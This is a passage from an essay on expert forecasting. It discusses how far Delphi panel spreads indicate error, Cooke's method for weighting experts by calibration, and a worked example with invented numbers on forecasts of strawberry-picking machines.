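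One question, about when machines would show significant intelligence, was so vague that at least a quarter of the answers were "never". The organisers changed it to ask when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The middle half of the answers then ran from 1985 to 2025, and in the next round from 1984 to 2000. But the experts had also seen each other's answers by then, and Gordon and Helmer admit that rewording did not generally improve agreement. In the fusion forecasts of 2003 to 2006, the choice of milestone accounted for about 37% of the variance.

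The weapons panel forecast when new weapons would be ready, first assuming that development continued as usual and then with no stated condition. In the typical case, the range of answers was about 1.4 times as wide without the condition, because the experts also had to guess whether the government would start a crash programme. If the standard deviation changes in the same proportion, stating the condition roughly halves the variance.

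Gordon and Helmer also found that the middle half of a panel's answers spanned about as many years as the median answer was away. If the median was 30 years away, the middle half typically ran from 20 to 50 years. Joseph Martino, who analysed more than forty Delphi forecasts in 1970, confirmed that the spread grows with distance when one panel forecasts related events. However, the relation differed between panels and did not hold for unrelated events. No single correction for distance therefore works for every panel, and a spread is best compared with those of the same panel's forecasts of similar things.

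Gordon and Helmer's science panel predicted controlled fusion power in 1986, with the middle half of the answers between 1980 and 2000. A 20-year range is ordinary for an event expected in 22 years, so nobody could have told from the spread that the panel was badly wrong.

Martino looked at forecasts of 1,500 events and found that people tended to be consistently early or consistently late, though not by much. Some of the spread may therefore reflect temperament, which one can estimate from a person's forecasts on other subjects.

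### Does convergence bring accuracy?

In Gordon and Helmer's study, the final range of answers was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. Their panel on automation converged on 1990 for a machine with a high IQ, but no such machine existed even in 2000. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports on a follow-up with the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

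Experiments show that convergence can mislead. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, gave students questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. After they saw a summary of the group's answers, the group's median changed on 140 of 220 questions, and 64% of those changes were improvements, which is better than chance. But the students moved much more strongly towards the group's median than towards the truth, so Dalkey concluded that the gain in accuracy was "not commensurate with the reduction in spread". Showing them other people's reasons did not help.

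The students could have half-remembered the answers to such questions, so Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, asked 151 students about events up to six months ahead. After feedback, the groups' average error fell by only about 4%. On 29 of the 32 questions, the ratio of error to spread rose, typically by a factor of 1.8, so the spread must have fallen by nearly half.

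This fits the error identity. If everyone moves towards the middle, the typical person becomes more accurate, but the middle can be as wrong as before.

Spread was a more useful warning of error before the students saw each other's answers. Dalkey and Brown found a correlation of 0.63 between spread and error in first-round predictions, compared with 0.39 for almanac questions. This supports treating a wide spread as a sign of larger error, at least when students forecast the next few months.

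Sackman, another RAND researcher, argued that Delphi produces agreement through group suggestion rather than genuine consensus. Delphi's supporters could reply that anonymity at least protects people from pressure by the most outspoken participant. There is little evidence on either side, since *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* notes that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions.

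Helmer (1967) reports in *Analysis of the Future* that in a few cases a panel's opinions gathered around two different values instead of converging on one, perhaps because people had different data or interpreted the same data differently. Those cases may be the most useful for studying the causes of disagreement. To measure a spread, it makes sense to keep Delphi's anonymity and clearer questions without showing anyone the median.

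### Density forecasts and Cooke's method

Dalkey also asked some students for ranges instead of single numbers. Combining the ranges for each question gave a distribution that was, on average, three times as wide as the spread of single answers. The spread of single answers therefore left out most of the uncertainty.

Forecasters who give narrow ranges that do not overlap may be relying on rival theories, as may have happened with the clusters in American inflation forecasts from 1979 to 1981. They may also just be overconfident, so it helps to know whose ranges are reliable.

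Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to find out, which Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. It begins with about ten questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

A well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss about one true answer in ten. Missing two out of ten could easily be bad luck, since a well-calibrated expert would miss at least two about one time in four. The probability of missing at least five is only about one in 600. Cooke's score for statistical accuracy is a probability of this kind, but it also takes into account how the answers are distributed within the ranges. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could always be right by giving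 very wide ones. The product of the two scores determines the weight given to the expert's other forecasts.

Most experts do poorly on the first score. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. Weighting the experts by their scores gave better results than weighting them equally in 32 of the 33.

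That comparison favors the method because it tests the weights on the same questions used to set them. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes how researchers have therefore split the questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. In a later test of this kind, the weighted combination still scored better overall in 26 of the 33 applications, mainly because its ranges were narrower. Its statistical accuracy was lower than that of equal weighting. The method also takes a lot of work; *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane) calls it "fairly demanding".

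The scores may be more useful than the weights for studying disagreement. The 90% ranges of two well-calibrated experts can fail to overlap on at most 20% of questions, by the same reasoning that limits how often one expert can say 95% and another 5%. The main difficulty is that the test questions have to be about things people can check soon, and someone who is well calibrated about next year's battery prices may not be well calibrated about aircraft in 2050.

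### From raw spread to remaining spread

Suppose four agricultural engineers forecast how many years it will be until machines can pick strawberries. An interviewer questions each engineer separately, makes the question more specific each time, and never shows them the others' answers.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Variance | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will machines pick strawberries? | 5 | 15 | 35 | 45 | 250 | |
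| When will a machine pick a whole field as cheaply as people do? | 6 | 12 | 28 | 34 | 130 | 120 |
| The same, if pickers' wages rise only as fast as prices | 7 | 11 | 25 | 29 | 85 | 45 |
| The same, in strict confidence | 9 | 11 | 25 | 27 | 65 | 20 |

At first A was thinking of the first machine on sale, and D of the year when most farms would own one. They had also assumed different wages. Finally, A runs a company that makes picking machines and D works for an agency that supplies human pickers, so each had shaded the public answer a little. The milestone accounts for 48% of the original variance, wages for 18% and incentives for 8%. The other 26% remains. (These shares could change if the interviewer fixed wages before the milestone.)

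The middle half of the remaining answers runs from about 10 to 26 years, a range of 16 years for an event 18 years away. That is wide for a panel answering one clear question. Relative to the time until the event, it is nearly as wide as the typical range in Gordon and Helmer's study, and they said that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous.

The interviewer then asks for density forecasts. A and B are each 90% sure that the machine will arrive within 16 years, and C and D are each 90% sure that it will take more than 18. The engineers have split into two pairs, with mean forecasts of 10 and 26 years. The variance between the pairs is 8² = 64, which is nearly all of the remaining 65.

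The forecasts might form two clusters just because one pair has older information, not because the pairs hold different theories. To check, the interviewer asks what would happen if farmers stripped the leaves from the plants so that the machine's camera could see every berry. A and B say the machine would pick as well as a person, because finding the fruit is the only hard part. C and D say stripping the leaves would hardly help, because rubber fingers firm enough to pull off a ripe strawberry also bruise it. All four agree that a trial on stripped plants would change their minds if the result contradicted their prediction. The pairs therefore disagree about the mechanism, and an afternoon's trial in a field could settle much of the dispute.

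If all four had predicted the same result for the stripped plants, the remaining gap would probably have come from something else, such as different views of how fast companies can turn a prototype into a product. Real disputes are rarely this clear-cut, as the eight-week debate about AI risk showed.

### The likelihood ratio again

The earlier calculation gave a wide spread a probability of 70% without understanding and 40% with it. Much of that 40% came from vague milestones, different budgets and incentives, which can push apart the forecasts of people who understand a technology perfectly well. Suppose that after the tests have removed these causes, a wide remaining spread is still 70% likely without understanding but only 10% likely with it. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.75 to 7, and for a reader who starts at even odds

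P(not understood | wide remaining spread) = (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.88.

The raw spread raised the same reader's estimate only to 64%. A reader who starts at 20% now also ends at 64%, so the evidence can outweigh a fair amount of initial doubt.

These numbers are invented too. The tests might also lower the 70%, since people who don't understand a machine can still disagree about milestones. If it fell to 50%, the result would be 83%. The reverse inference also gets stronger. At 70% and 10%, a narrow remaining spread raises the probability of understanding from 50% to 75%, if the experts have not copied one another.

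The 88% is the probability that the experts as a group do not understand the mechanism, which includes cases where some of them do. Suppose the reader starts with a 50% chance that the experts generally understand it, a 25% chance that only one camp does, and a 25% chance that nobody does. A wide remaining spread is about as likely when one camp is right as when both are wrong, so we can assign it a probability of 70% in either case. The 88% then splits equally between those two cases, and the probability that *nobody* understands the mechanism is only about 44%.

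More precise forecasts of the date would not separate those two cases, because the forecasts are equally likely in both. The trial on stripped plants might separate them. If the machine picks those plants as well as a person would, A and B were right about what was holding it back, even though the four forecasts were still just as far apart.
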